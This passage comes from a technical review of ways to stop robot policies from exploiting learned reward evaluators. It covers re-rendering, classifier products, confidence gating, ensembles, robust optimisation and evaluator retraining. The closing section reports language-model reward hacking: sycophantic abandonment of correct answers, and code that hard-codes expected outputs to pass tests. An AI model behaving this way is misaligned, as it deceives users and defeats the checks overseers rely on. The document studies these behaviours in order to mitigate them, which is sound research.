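In stacking, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent, and none of the three trained policies stacked the wrong cube in any test. In the drawer task, results matched those from training on true completion. When these drawer policies ran on the real arm, 10.8 per cent of attempts were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2 per cent for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Success was about the same. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the reset explains the improvement.

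The method needs a simulator that can move objects and redraw the scene, but it needs no outcome labels. It also needs a list of the objects that matter, which an instruction like "clear the table" doesn't provide. Sometimes the robot has to move an unnamed object, such as a plate that blocks the sink, to finish the job, and putting the plate back could make a success look like a failure.

Re-rendering also removes side effects from the images. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program redraws it upright before Robometer scores the attempt. In the drawer runs, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, successful or not, rose by 4.7 points, about as much as when true completion was the reward. The re-rendered reward removed the incentive to open that drawer but didn't penalize opening it.

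### Multiplying by a classifier trained on true labels

Luo and colleagues' other successful repair uses the small success classifier mentioned earlier. They trained it on 384 drawer attempts, 91 of them successes, labelled from the simulator's state. The classifier's input includes only a summary of the policy's own camera features near the end of the attempt and how they differ from those at the start. The reward is Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's estimated probability of success, so an attempt needs to do well on both to earn a high reward.

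Wrong-object failures had dominated the highest Robometer scores, but after the multiplication, the 16 top-ranked attempts were all successes. Training policies on the product raised their success rate by 15.5 points, nearly twice the gain from Robometer alone, and their wrong-object failures barely changed.

However, policies trained on the classifier alone did just as well on both counts, so Robometer added no measurable benefit once the classifier was available. This repair is closer to replacing the general-purpose evaluator with a specialised one than to fixing it.

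One task needs fairly few labelled attempts (384, about a thirteenth of a training run), but a new task needs new labels. Some of the labelled attempts came from policies that had already trained on learned evaluators. That probably helped, because the classifier had seen attempts that exploit an evaluator. A classifier trained only on the starting policy's attempts might be easier to exploit. Demo2Reward's optimised instructions, described earlier, add task-specific information with fewer labels.

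### Rewarding only confident progress

An evaluator could also withhold the reward when its judgment is uncertain, much like the rule for generated videos with missing evidence. *RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) presents an evaluator that does this with one successful demonstration per task.

A program cuts a demonstration into overlapping clips of five frames and gives each a progress value from 0 to 1 according to its position. During training, a network compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration and finds the best match. The robot receives a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and the progress value is higher than any it has reached before, so hovering near the goal brings no more reward than arriving there once. The threshold for a strong enough match comes from comparing the demonstration with itself, so the method needs no recorded failures. The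 network learned to compare clips by training on ordinary videos, without robot data.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this confidence gate's effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt collected half as much reward as the successful one with the gate, about 1.89 times as much without it, and 0.88 times as much with Robometer's progress estimates. One pair of attempts can't establish a typical ratio, but removing the gate also slowed or weakened learning on both simulated tasks where they tested this. A gate that was too strict also did harm, because it blocked real progress.

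They then trained policies on a real two-armed robot for 90 episodes per task and tested each in 30 trials.

| Task | Before training | Binary success reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 33% | 77% | 67% | 97% |
| Pick up eraser | 17% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Hand over object | 7% | 47% | 17% | 77% |
| Fold clothes | 7% | 23% | 30% | 83% |

RARM did best on every task, and its lead over the success reward was largest in folding, where the robot rarely completed all three stages by chance. These runs don't isolate the gate's effect, because RARM also had a demonstration of the task and Robometer didn't.

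RARM relies on a demonstration, which limits where it can work. Yang and colleagues expect trouble with tasks that repeat a stage, because similar images then belong to different progress values. The kitchen task from the beginning has this problem because the agent picks up the same cup twice. RARM may also fail to reward a policy whose solution is quite different from the demonstration. The gate only stops errors that come with a weak match, so it would not stop an evaluator's confident error about which drawer to open.

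### Ensembles and worst-case training

An *ensemble* averages the scores of several evaluators, or gives them less weight when they disagree. This reduces errors that only one member makes, but not necessarily errors that all members share. If every member's mean score for wrong-object failures is above its mean for all attempts, the same is true of their average. On the drawer policy's attempts, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts, and RoboReward-8B gave them 0.95 against 0.79. Averaging the two evaluators gives 0.78 against about 0.56, so the pre-training check, which compares these means, would still flag the ensemble. Measuring disagreement wouldn't reveal the problem, since both evaluators make the same mistake.

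A more cautious approach is to assume that the evaluator is wrong in the worst possible way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. Let R be the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and m its mean under the new policy. Training then maximises

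r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the reference policy. If the true reward is one of the functions considered, the new policy improves on the reference by at least this amount, in standard deviations of the true reward. The policy must also stay within situations and actions that the reference policy sometimes reaches.

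If the proxy rises by m = 1 and the χ² divergence is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when the correlation r is 0.9. When r is 0.4, the bound is −0.52, so the same rise in the proxy could come with a loss. A weakly correlated proxy therefore justifies only small changes in behaviour.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a grid world and a language model. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that only penalised distance from the reference policy, and its true rewards were competitive. On the language model, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly. There is no principled way to choose r, and Liu and colleagues selected values ranging from 0.3 to 0.9.

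The method may also work less well against wrong-drawer openings than against new exploits. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14 per cent of attempts, so a policy can do this more often without departing far from familiar behaviour. A general penalty on change would also limit successes, as gentler optimisation did.

### Retraining the evaluator

The remaining option is to correct the evaluator's mistakes as policy training exposes them. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene, but they didn't train an evaluator on such examples.

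*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, 2025) describes a robot evaluator that keeps learning while the policy trains. It estimates progress towards a goal from video, and an adversarial update lowers its estimates for observations unlike those in its training data. This needs no human labels, but it assumes that unfamiliar observations indicate poor progress, so a policy that discovers a new way to succeed could lose reward at first.

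Human feedback avoids that assumption but doesn't guarantee steady improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested an evaluator that kept learning from new preferences in a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. True performance fell after some batches of preferences and recovered after others. After 1,800 preferences, the evaluator still scored an agent that stayed at one tomato plant above one that visited them all. The comparisons it had learned from always ranked more visits to tomatoes higher, so they didn't distinguish returning to one plant from visiting another.

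Retraining the evaluator also makes its old scores obsolete. An algorithm such as IQL, which learns from stored attempts, would need the evaluator to score them again after each update. Wan and colleagues mention PEBBLE, an earlier method based on human preferences that does this.

The most direct comparison of retraining with other repairs comes from language models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find answers that a frozen evaluator overrates. A small second network, the auditor, learned to recognise these answers from the evaluator's internal activations. In later training, the reward was the evaluator's score multiplied by a power of the auditor's estimate that the answer was genuine, much like the product reward in the drawer task. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. *Sycophancy*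 here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and *code gaming* means passing visible tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Evaluator's score alone | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of evaluators | 49.8% | 40.6% |
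| Evaluator retrained on the exploits found | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Score multiplied by the auditor's estimate | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining beat the ensemble on both problems, but much of the code gaming remained. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining the evaluator is a one-time fix that the policy eventually gets around. Their auditor is also frozen during the final training, so its advantage may come from using information in the activations that the score leaves out. On 1,000 high-scoring answers, the evaluator's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. A roboticist could try the same method with an open evaluator such as Robometer, but not with a proprietary model that returns only its answer.
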